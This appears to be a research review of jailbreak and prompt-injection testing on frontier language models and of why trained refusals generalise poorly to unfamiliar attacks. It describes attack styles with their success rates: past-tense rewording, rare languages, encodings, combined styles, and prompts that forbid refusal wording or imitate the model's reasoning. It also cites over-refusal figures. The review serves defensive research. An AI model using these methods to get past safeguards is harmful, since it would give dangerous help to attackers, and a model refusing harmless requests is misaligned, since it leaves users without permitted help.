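This reaches 75% only when t is about 98%. In biology, the grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks and raised no false alarms, so an attack that worked every time would score about 67% on average and usually miss the threshold. This may be part of the reason neither random search nor the expert's attacks found a universal biological jailbreak on Grok 4.5. The grader's errors probably aren't spread evenly, though, since ten of the expert's attacks passed the biology threshold on the older Grok 4.3. Strong attacks may produce more explicit answers, which are easier to grade.

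Timm and colleagues argue that the jailbreaks the grader missed don't affect the comparison between models, because its error rates were similar across models. That holds for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it missed 23.0% and 24.7%. But the hand-labelled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no real jailbreaks, and the sample had no answers from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader's miss rate on the two models with perfect scores is therefore unknown, though it would have to be very high to hide a gap as large as the one FAR.AI found.

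False alarms hardly affect a test with a 75% threshold, but they can ruin one that counts any success within many attempts. With a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and independent errors, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 69% of goals within 50 attempts. Testers who use that measure should recheck every apparent success, as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did when it tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. Rechecking removes false alarms, but it can't recover jailbreaks that the first grader missed. Finding those requires reading a sample of the apparent refusals too.

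### What no successes in 1,000 attacks means

If a share p of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 draws would be (1 − p)^1,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. FAR.AI's result therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks drawn in the same way would pass its test on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts when none succeed.

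A limit of 0.3% is less reassuring when there are more than 100 million possible combinations, since 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The limit is also an average over 23 basic approaches. Each had only about 43 random attacks, so the limit for any single approach is roughly 7%.

The lower bound of $14,200 comes from the same reasoning. Dividing by zero successes would give an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues calculated the cost as if the search had found about three. The bound therefore depends heavily on how long they searched. It is the same for the two models with no successful attacks and for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show which of them would be hardest to break with more effort.

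The 0.3% limit doesn't apply to attacks chosen in other ways. The expert's 500 attacks also failed on both models, which is encouraging, but they reflect one person's judgement and aren't a random sample of what experts might try. All 1,500 attacks were also static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack based on the model's response because these cost much more to run, although they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch.

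FAR.AI presents the leaderboard as a minimum standard, so failing it is strong evidence that safeguards are weak, but passing it is only modest evidence that they are strong.

Public testing is beginning to cover more persistent attackers. Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 and says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker's tests showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

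### Testing a model and testing a system

FAR.AI sent its attacks through the companies' ordinary programming interfaces, so an attempt could fail because the model refused or because a filter blocked it. This is the right test for someone worried about misuse of the product, but it provides much less evidence about whether refusal training generalises.

Crediting a complete system's results to its refusal training can greatly overstate how well that training works. Business Standard reports that in a test of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, adding the filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

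A developer can measure what refusal training contributes by switching off the filters and running the same attacks on the model before and after training. Switching the filters back on then shows what they add. The combined result can't be predicted from each layer's results alone, because it also depends on how often both layers miss the same attacks. If training stops 80% of attacks and a filter stops 90%, then 2% get past both when the failures are independent, but 10% do when the model also misses every attack the filter misses.

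Outside testers can separate the model's refusals from the filters' blocks only with the developer's help. Anthropic gave government red-teamers its classifiers' scores and versions of its models trained only to be helpful. These versions let testers see what an attack gets through the filters when the model itself doesn't refuse. Public leaderboards are compiled without this access, so a company's improved score could come entirely from a new filter.

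### Whole conversations

Many tests consist of one message and one graded reply. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites reviews which found that most safety evaluations at the time worked this way. FAR.AI also sends follow-up messages, but these are fixed and don't depend on the model's replies.

In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests. Business Standard describes one example in which a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals an intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to each answer, so the conversation can go differently each time. If the tested model gives an inappropriate answer at any point,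 it fails the whole conversation.

That standard is sensible, but it makes the result depend on the length of the conversation. A model with a 1% chance of failing at each turn would fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations if the turns were independent. Comparisons between models therefore need the same limit on turns, as well as the same number of attempts.

Anthropic also warns against using refusal rates alone, since a model that refuses every question about suicide may score well and still fail someone who needs support. Graders can pass harmful answers, for example by marking one as safe because it contains a warning. If test questions have leaked into the training data, the model may do well by recognising them, so Anthropic recommends fresh and varied questions. It advises developers to distinguish tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused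 the behaviour. Most leaderboards only observe behaviour, but showing that training on one attack style protects against another requires a causal test.

### How serious a success is

Counting successful jailbreaks treats one that produces public information the same as one that provides real help with an attack. Anthropic, which has published a draft severity scale, argues that companies and governments can't discuss these risks consistently without an agreed scale. Researchers who report jailbreaks run into the same problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that the companies listen to reports from FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute the severity of the findings.

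The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a shared scale for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that it has four scores, each from zero to three:

- *Capability gain* is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other tools already allow.
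- *Capability scope* is how many kinds of task it works for.
- *Ease of deployment* is how easily someone can use it.
- *Ease of discovery* is how easily others could find it.

Capability gain matters most and limits the overall rating. Getting a model to help knock a website offline may score zero, because attackers can already buy that service. Ordinary security practices should deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, though it can still do harm. The baseline will also rise as other tools improve, so a jailbreak that scores three in 2026 might score less in 2028. The Forum was taking comments on this first version until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then.

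FAR.AI's results cover only part of such a scale. Its threshold for universal jailbreaks measures scope within a domain, and its cost estimate roughly indicates how easy they are to discover. The results don't measure capability gain, because Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate or would have helped an attacker. They cite evidence that jailbreaking reduces answer quality less in more capable models, so it would be unwise to assume that the answers were useless. Experts in each domain would need to assess a sample of the successful answers to find out.

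## What the tests show about unfamiliar attack styles

In 2023 and 2024, a chatbot that refused a harmful request would often answer it after a small change of wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) showed in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that rephrasing harmful requests as questions about the past raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, counting an attack as successful if any of 20 rewordings worked. Changing the language also weakened refusals. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training text as in widely used ones.

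In both cases, adding examples of the change to the training data helped. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense, and Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on automatically generated safety data in several languages. So developers could repair a weakness once they knew about it, but we can't tell from these results whether training on some changes prepares a model for others.

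The past-tense weakness was also still present in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Key Findings from Anthropic × OpenAI Joint Safety Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks relatively well, while Anthropic's Claude models were weaker against past-tense requests. The comparison is rough because errors in the automated grading accounted for some of the differences.

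### Wording and format

A user can change the form of a harmful request without trying to disguise it. For example, a reader who wants the library's assistant to name the murderers in ten novels might ask for a list or a poem. The assistant should refuse both, because either would give away the endings.

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, tested whether models are this consistent. They took harmful requests from seven public test sets and had GPT-4o separate what the user wanted from the *style pattern*, the words that only set the form of the answer. After dropping the 4% of requests in which GPT-4o found no style pattern, they gave 36 models the remaining 2,134 requests, each with and without its pattern.

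Of the 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when the request included its style pattern. The increase was largest for Mistral's models and smallest for the Llama and Gemma families, where the rate sometimes fell. Larger or newer models did not do significantly better. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Removing the style pattern from a request can reduce it to a bare phrase. A model may respond with a harmless definition because the phrase contains no instruction, and this may explain part of the increase. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in a controlled experiment where Xiao and colleagues added the style patterns themselves.

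The researchers then looked at the OLMo models' public training data. Style patterns that helped harmful requests succeed shared more word pairs with the ordinary instructions in that data. This suggested that a model might learn to associate a format with harmless requests, so they tested the idea directly.

Researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 1,000 harmless instructions, written in a different form for each copy: with their original varied wording, with no style pattern, as requests for lists, or as requests for poems. They then tested every copy on the harmful requests in each of these forms.

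All of this training weakened refusals, although it contained nothing harmful. The attack success rate rose most when the harmful requests had the same form as the training data. Training on lists did the most damage overall, and training on varied wording did the least. Training on lists also weakened refusals of requests in other forms. Since the requests were the same for every copy, the form of the training data must have caused these differences. It made little difference whether the style pattern came at the beginning or the end of the request.

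SafeStyle, the researchers' remedy, adds a few safety examples in the same form as the rest of the training data. If a developer trains an assistant on 10,000 harmless requests for poems, SafeStyle adds 50 examples of how to handle harmful requests for poems. The next table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 10,000 harmless examples of each form. The harmful test requests were in the same form as the training examples.

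| Form | No safety examples | 50 safety examples with varied wording | 50 safety examples in the same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching the form made a large difference for poems and legal documents but hardly any for lists. Matching also mattered less when the training data came in many forms. Training on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 varied instructions, raised the model's attack success rate by 41.6 points without safety examples, but lowered it by 3.7 points with ordinary safety examples and by 4.5 points with SafeStyle. A developer therefore gains most from SafeStyle when training a model for a specialised job, such as drafting legal documents.

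Another workable remedy is to limit how much training can change the first few tokens of an answer. With this method, Llama's attack success rate never rose by more than 0.6 points in these six tests, but the quality of its ordinary answers improved less than with SafeStyle in five of the six forms.

Xiao and colleagues report that SafeStyle also kept models safe on forms absent from its training, but their main comparison used forms that the safety examples covered. For poems, 50 safety examples in that form did far more than 50 in mixed forms. This result is useful to developers who know what form harmful requests will take, but less encouraging about forms that nobody has anticipated.

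### Languages, encodings and combinations

A developer can cover natural languages fairly systematically because the languages are known and software can translate existing safety examples. Encodings are harder to cover because a user can invent a new one. GPT-Red learned to hide a banned word by encoding it, without being given a list of codes.

Recent results rarely show how well refusals learned in one language carry over to another. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and its opponents on a broader mix of languages than earlier prompt-injection datasets had. That is probably good for security, but it leaves fewer unfamiliar languages to test. OpenAI reports its latest jailbreak scores by type of harm, not by language. To measure generalisation, it would have to leave a language out of safety training, test the model in that language, then add it to the training before release.

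Covering each attack style separately may not protect a model against combinations of them. In a 2026 experiment on OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, combining styles that the model mostly resisted individually raised the attack success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. Twenty styles can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a developer can't collect human attacks for every combination, though an automated attacker can try many more than people can.

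### New tasks: GPT-5.6 and prompt injection

The most detailed held-out tests of a current model's training cover prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red and held back several kinds of attack and task for testing.

| Test | What they kept out of training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks | The more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, a range that also covers the next two tests |
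| New datasets | One set of tasks from each domain, such as web search | Within the same range |
| New domain | All agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs software | Within the same range |
| Repeated red-teaming | The scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, with GPT-Red writing new attacks | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Human attacks | Attacks by people in that competition | None succeeded, after the team corrected one grading error |

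Some of the test cases have ambiguous instructions or wrong labels, so no model could score 100% on all of them. The range of 50% to 89% therefore somewhat understates how well GPT-5.6 did.

The tests differ in how unfamiliar their attacks are. The stronger attacks came from the same source as the training attacks but were more effective, so this test measures resistance to harder examples of familiar kinds. The new datasets have different tasks and scenarios, but GPT-5.6's training had included attacks on web search and other tools.

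Only the agentic coding test is clearly *out of distribution*, meaning that its cases fall outside the range covered in training. GPT-5.6 had not been trained on any of GPT-Red's attacks on this type of work, yet it resisted more than half of them. However, it had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks on other tasks, and GPT-Red may have used many of the same tricks in a software project as on a web page. The result therefore supports generalisation to new tasks more than to new attack styles.

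The human attacks came from a different source, but people had written them months earlier to break other models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. The scenarios also involved models using software tools, which GPT-5.6's adversarial training had covered. A perfect score against these attacks is a good sign, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 would withstand the same people if they could adapt their attacks to it.

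In the repeated red-teaming exercise, GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI left out the product's other protections. An attack success rate below 4% is impressive under these conditions. Each model from GPT-5.3 onwards had done better than the last. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so this exercise doesn't show how well the model would resist an equally persistent attacker with a different style.

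Wallace and colleagues also tested direct prompt injection, which comes from the user's own message. One class of these attacks imitates the model's private reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts in this class, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had already been trained substantially against attacks, but not against a strong automated attacker, so its score is good evidence that the earlier training didn't generalise to this class. GPT-Red often used this kind of attack, and the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 very likely included it, so GPT-5.6's score mainly shows that the later training fixed this weakness.

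OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, and the results suggest that tests with familiar attackers overstate a model's resistance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, gives two measures of resistance to hidden instructions. In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. Gray Swan replayed 1,810 attacks from its early-2026 competitions and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. This chance fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a drop by a factor of roughly three.

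The number of attempts doesn't explain the difference. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's figures would still imply a fourteenfold fall over 15 attempts, from about 44% to 3%. Some of the difference may be unrelated to generalisation, because the scenarios differed and Gray Swan had selected its attacks. Still, the difference is consistent with Astra having learned to resist GPT-Red's methods better than other attackers'.

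*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's results, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 roughly ten times ahead of Astra on prompt injection. The models differ in too many ways for that lead to show which training method works better.

### New attackers: trained refusals in GPT-6 Astra

Jailbreak results are more relevant to refusals, and OpenAI publishes some for its models, tested without the filters that protect the finished products. For the simpler of its two tests, attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote a fixed set of prompts meant to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

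OpenAI reports only the combined score for both halves, but we can work out a minimum refusal rate for the held-out half. Suppose there are 400 cyber prompts, 200 of them held out, and Astra fails on 34, which gives its score of 91.5%. Even if all 34 failures were among the held-out prompts, Astra would have refused the other 166, or 83%. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each type of harm.

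| Type of harm | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Minimum for Astra on held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biological, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

Astra's refusals therefore generalised well to prompts from an attacker it had not trained against, but those prompts may not have used new attack styles. Two attackers can find the same tricks, particularly if they are similar models with similar targets, and OpenAI doesn't report how much the two sets of prompts overlapped.

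The improvement over the older models is also exaggerated, because the attackers had searched for prompts that broke earlier models, as OpenAI points out. Gray Swan's comparison of two Gemini models had the same flaw.

OpenAI later added results for two cheaper models that had the same types of training. GPT-6 Sol refused between 79.8% and 90.5% of the jailbreaks, depending on the type of harm, and GPT-6 Luna between 73.0% and 89.3%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of every kind.

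Astra also became slightly more cautious in biology. In a separate test without filters, it refused 2.2% of harmless biological requests, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of safe answers to the most dangerous requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%. Most users would probably never notice the extra refusals, which are far fewer than the CHASE model's and too rare to explain the jump in the jailbreak scores.

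The older models' scores suggest that resistance to prompt injection doesn't automatically bring resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's prompt injections and resisted them far better than its predecessors, yet GPT-5.6 Sol refused no more of the biological jailbreaks than GPT-5.5 did. The way the attackers chose their targets could have affected how the two models ranked, but a large general gain in resistance should still have been visible. The absence of such a gain fits with GPT-Red's lighter training on jailbreaks.

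### Longer conversations

Refusals that hold up against a single message may fail later in a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, includes an example that doesn't involve jailbreaks. The new version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe answers 93.4% of the time on a standard set of difficult conversations about self-harm, almost the same as the previous model's 93.7%. In simulated conversations that changed in response to each answer, it scored 90.1%, down from the previous model's 96.7%. OpenAI found no increase in bad answers when it tried the new version with real users, so the problem may be exaggerated by the simulations or too rare for a trial to detect.

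OpenAI also tests jailbreaks over several turns, again without the full set of filters. The attackers are adaptive and based on OpenAI's internal red-teaming exercises. When an attacker has 20 attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all of them.

In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on this test as other recent models. OpenAI was still revising the test and called the results "directional rather than definitive". It had also run the model at its lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped.

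Astra did better than its predecessors on the multi-turn test, which was run without the model's filters. OpenAI had kept the test's attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. The result is the best evidence so far that trained refusals can generalise to new jailbreaks. It is stronger evidence than the higher scores on fixed prompts because the attackers could adapt their attacks to look for weaknesses in Astra itself.

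According to the commentary on the system card, Astra's worst-case score is still "far from 100%", and somebody determined to jailbreak the model will succeed. We also can't tell which part of the training produced the gains. OpenAI attributes them to new robustness techniques but doesn't publish a comparison that adds or removes the techniques one at a time.

### What the filters add

Astra was harder to exploit with its filters on. OpenAI reran known cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations of them, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. None led to a successful exploit. Searches for new methods did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. ExploitBench is a useful measure because it checks whether a jailbreak gives the attacker something that works, instead of counting every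 answer that isn't a refusal.

Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. They had more information than an ordinary attacker, including which layer had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own automated testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of this automated work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours to run the target model alone. (The estimate is in units of Nvidia's older A100 processor, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier budget.)

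SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on and plain requests as well as harmless ones.

The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The refusals include answers that SecureBio's graders judged too thin to be useful. The filters are tuned separately from the model, so developers have to check both the model and the complete system for over-refusal.

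The complete GPT-5.6 Sol product, including its filters, withstood all 1,500 attacks in FAR.AI's leaderboard test. Without filters, the model refused only 6% to 10% of OpenAI's biological jailbreaks. The two tests used different attacks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the filters' effect, but the filters probably account for much of the product's resistance.

OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same attacks. This is sensible because an unfamiliar attack style could get past both if they were trained on the same attacks.

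### Which training data generalises best

The evidence is strongest for training against automated attacks, particularly when the attacker keeps learning. In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that wrote attacks from a prompt, a fixed model that could also test and revise its attacks, and a model that learned through self-play. On held-out tests of direct prompt injection, the defender trained through self-play improved fastest and finished with the highest score. However, none of the copies trained on human attacks, and the experiment didn't cover refusals of harmful requests.

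The evidence for refusals is more mixed. The CHASE model resisted new attack methods but also refused most harmless look-alikes, so some of its apparent generalisation may have been indiscriminate refusal. Consistency training gave excellent results on new harmful requests, but those requests used the same role-play style as its training. Astra did well against unfamiliar attackers without a large rise in over-refusal, though OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of Astra's training data came from people and how much from models.

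Preference training without a deliberate search for attacks looks weakest. The early models had learned to refuse plainly worded requests but failed after a change of tense or language, and most of the models that Xiao and colleagues tested were sensitive even to an ordinary change of format. But these models differ from Astra in size, age and amount of safety training. The small experiment by Meade and colleagues compared preference training with imitation, so it doesn't show how preference labels compare with attacks.

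The effect of training on human attacks is the hardest to judge. Wallace and colleagues argue that the available collections are small enough for a model to learn their particular patterns and remain vulnerable to new ones. This is plausible, because crowdworkers and competitors often reused their favourite methods, but it isn't based on a measured comparison. OpenAI compared people with GPT-Red as attackers, but a better attacker doesn't necessarily produce better training data. A few hundred varied human attacks might teach a model more than thousands of nearly identical automated ones.

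No published experiment seems to have trained separate copies of the same model on equal numbers of ordinary preference labels, human attacks or automated attacks, then tested every copy on attack styles absent from all the training sets. The test attacks would have to come from both people and models, because a copy might do better against the kind of attacker it was trained on. Each copy would also need the same number of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or the copy that refused most often could appear to generalise best.

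Until somebody runs that comparison, a developer with a limited budget should probably put most of it into automated attacks and use people to find attack styles the automated attacker hasn't tried. The Gray Swan results for Astra support keeping people involved, since the model improved less on outside attacks than on GPT-Red's.

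## Why refusals fail to carry over, and training aimed at the causes

Whether developers should keep collecting attacks depends on why refusals fail. If a model answers a disguised request only because its training never included that disguise, adding more attacks to the training data will help, one disguise at a time. If the cause is how the model has learned to refuse, changing the training method may work better.

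### Competing goals and narrow safety data

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations that researchers still use. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a user can write a request that puts these goals in conflict. For example, a reader might give the library's assistant rules about the form of its answer that leave no room for a refusal.

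The second cause is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the assistant may understand a harmful request in a rare language or a code without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own red-teaming. One attack, which told the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal, worked on 25% of the requests with GPT-4. It never worked when they reversed its instructions, so the instructions themselves must have mattered, not just the odd format of the prompt.

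Their evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from comparing two models. Encoded requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% of the time on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't understand them. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could read the encoding, so a larger model may need more safety training just to be as safe as a smaller one.

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including one that worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack worked. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play framings, which suggests that it had learned to react to the framing, much as the CHASE model did later.

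The two explanations are hard to separate. Wei and colleagues couldn't see the companies' training data, and their strongest attacks drew on both ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation with combined attacks, on the theory that safety training didn't cover the combinations. That may be right, but combining attacks can also put more pressure on the model to comply.

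The two causes call for different remedies. For competing objectives, the developer has to decide which goal takes priority, as safe completions do by multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score. For mismatched generalisation, safety training has to cover the same range as the model's abilities. Wei and colleagues call this *safety-capability parity* and apply it to filters too, since a filter can't block a request written in a code it can't read.

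### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Another explanation is that safety training mainly changes the opening of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96% of their 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

Researchers tested how much the opening words of a refusal matter by supplying them to base models, which had had no safety training. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model can therefore look safe even if training has taught it little more than how to begin a refusal.

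They then compared, token by token, the probabilities that the safety-trained models and their base versions gave to harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

Ordinary training gives a model little practice at refusing once it has started to comply. When people write example answers, they don't start helping with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it trains the model on its own answers. Suppose a training run includes 10,000 harmful prompts with four answers each, and the model already opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time. Only about 40 of the 40,000 answers will begin by complying, so training rarely corrects how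 such answers continue.

The remedy is to add training examples in which the answer starts badly and then recovers. For instance, an answer might begin to describe the gardener's motive, then stop and decline to reveal the ending. Qi and colleagues report that this often improved resistance to several common attacks. They also proposed limiting how far later training can shift the first few tokens. The same kind of limit worked well in Xiao and colleagues' tests of format.

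*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reached a similar result by running preference training in stages. Across three models, this suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the effect lasted well into the answer. But the unsafe answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so the result measures how far into an answer the suppression lasts, not how well the models refuse harmful requests disguised in new ways.

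A model may also continue a harmful answer even though its activations contain a signal that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal is clear when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, even deep into a harmful answer. The signal is much weaker at the answer's own tokens.

Shallow refusals explain why a model rarely recovers once it has started to comply, but not why disguising a harmful request in an unfamiliar way gets it to start. Deeper training is therefore best seen as giving the model a second chance to refuse.

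### Looking for a shared cause

Refusal may also depend on a narrow internal feature. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that a single direction in a model's activations corresponds to refusal. If all jailbreaks worked by disturbing the same feature, a defence that protected it might stop even unseen attacks.

Kirch and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks have such a common signature. They built a dataset of 10,800 attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and ran it on five open models with three to eight billion parameters. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict whether each attack would succeed. The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

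The probes did well on new attempts that used familiar methods. For the harder test, the researchers left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn and trained a new probe without it. The last column gives the range of average accuracy across three types of probe.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar methods | Accuracy on left-out methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | at least 70% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | over 80% | 55–62% |
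| Llama 3.2 3B | over 80% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | over 80% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | at least 70% | 41–51% |

The probes often did worse than guessing on attack methods left out of their training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, and that probes like these can't find a single feature behind them all. They add that a shared feature could still exist in a form their probes missed.

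Part of the drop may arise because some methods worked far more often than others. On Llama 3.1, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best 40%. A probe could therefore score well by recognising which method was used, but this would not help it with methods missing from its training data.

However, the probes had learned more than correlations. When the researchers used them to push activations away from compliance, the models answered an average of 4.8% of plainly worded harmful requests, down from 21.0%. But this doesn't show that the same push would stop an unfamiliar attack.

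Ministral, the exception in the table, is also the only model without explicit safety training. Perhaps safety training blocks some routes to a harmful answer but leaves scattered gaps, so the attacks that still work have less in common. This is a guess, since the table includes only one model without that training.

If a developer trains an activation-reading filter on a few known attack styles, the filter's accuracy on those styles is weak evidence of its accuracy on a new one.

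### Reasoning over the written rules

OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment* in December 2024 for its reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. For the library's assistant, it would work like this:

1. A model receives a reader's request together with the relevant content rules. It reasons about how they apply, then answers.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results and keeps the good ones.
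3. The assistant trains to imitate the reasoning and the answers, but without the rules in the prompt, so it has to learn what they say.
4. In reinforcement learning, a grader with the rules scores the assistant's answers. It doesn't see the reasoning, because rewarding that directly could teach the assistant to write reasoning that merely looks good.

People write the rules but not the examples, so the method needs few labels, though the reasoning adds to the computing bill.

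The method addresses both of Wei and colleagues' explanations. The rules set out what the model should do when helpfulness and safety conflict, and the reasoning gives it a chance to translate or decode a request before judging it. The same ability that lets the model understand a disguised request can then help it refuse.

OpenAI reported that deliberative alignment reduced both jailbreaks and over-refusal, and improved behaviour in situations outside the training data. Later results are more mixed. OpenAI trained o3 this way, but o3 responded inconsistently to the pyrotechnics request, and OpenAI followed up with safe completions in 2025. OpenAI also used deliberative alignment on gpt-oss-20b, the small model that was so vulnerable to combined attack styles.

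A 2026 experiment compared training methods on the same requests, using three open models with eight or nine billion parameters. On two of them, training the model to imitate answers with written reasoning protected better against role play and similar framings than training it to imitate answers alone, but so did preference training. On the third, encoded requests still worked after every training method. The reasoning came from a larger model and wasn't necessarily about written rules, so the experiment tests deliberative alignment only indirectly. It does suggest that reasoning alone won't make a small model refuse encoded requests.

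### Simulating attacks inside the model

Developers can also use *steering*, which means adjusting a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. They usually learn the adjustment from known jailbreaks. Kirch and colleagues' results suggest that this will transfer poorly to other jailbreaks, and *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how poorly it transfers.

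They trained AlphaSteer, an existing steering method, on a small Mistral model, using one, two, three and then all six families of attack. They kept three of the families out of training until the last version. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score on those three, out of 100, where lower is safer.

| Attack families used in training | Average score on the same three families |
|---|---|
| None (undefended model) | 56.3 |
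| One other family | 32.8 |
| Two other families | 30.8 |
| Three other families | 29.6 |
| All six | 7.2 |

Training on the first attack family helped a good deal against attacks unlike it. Adding the second and third helped very little, and the score fell sharply only when training included the test families themselves. For this method, at least, training on more families mostly protected against attacks from those families.

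Chen and colleagues' own method uses no collected jailbreaks. It starts from plainly worded harmful requests that the model refuses, and searches for changes to the activations that would make it comply. If h is the activation for a refused request, a simulated jailbreak is

h + R × v,

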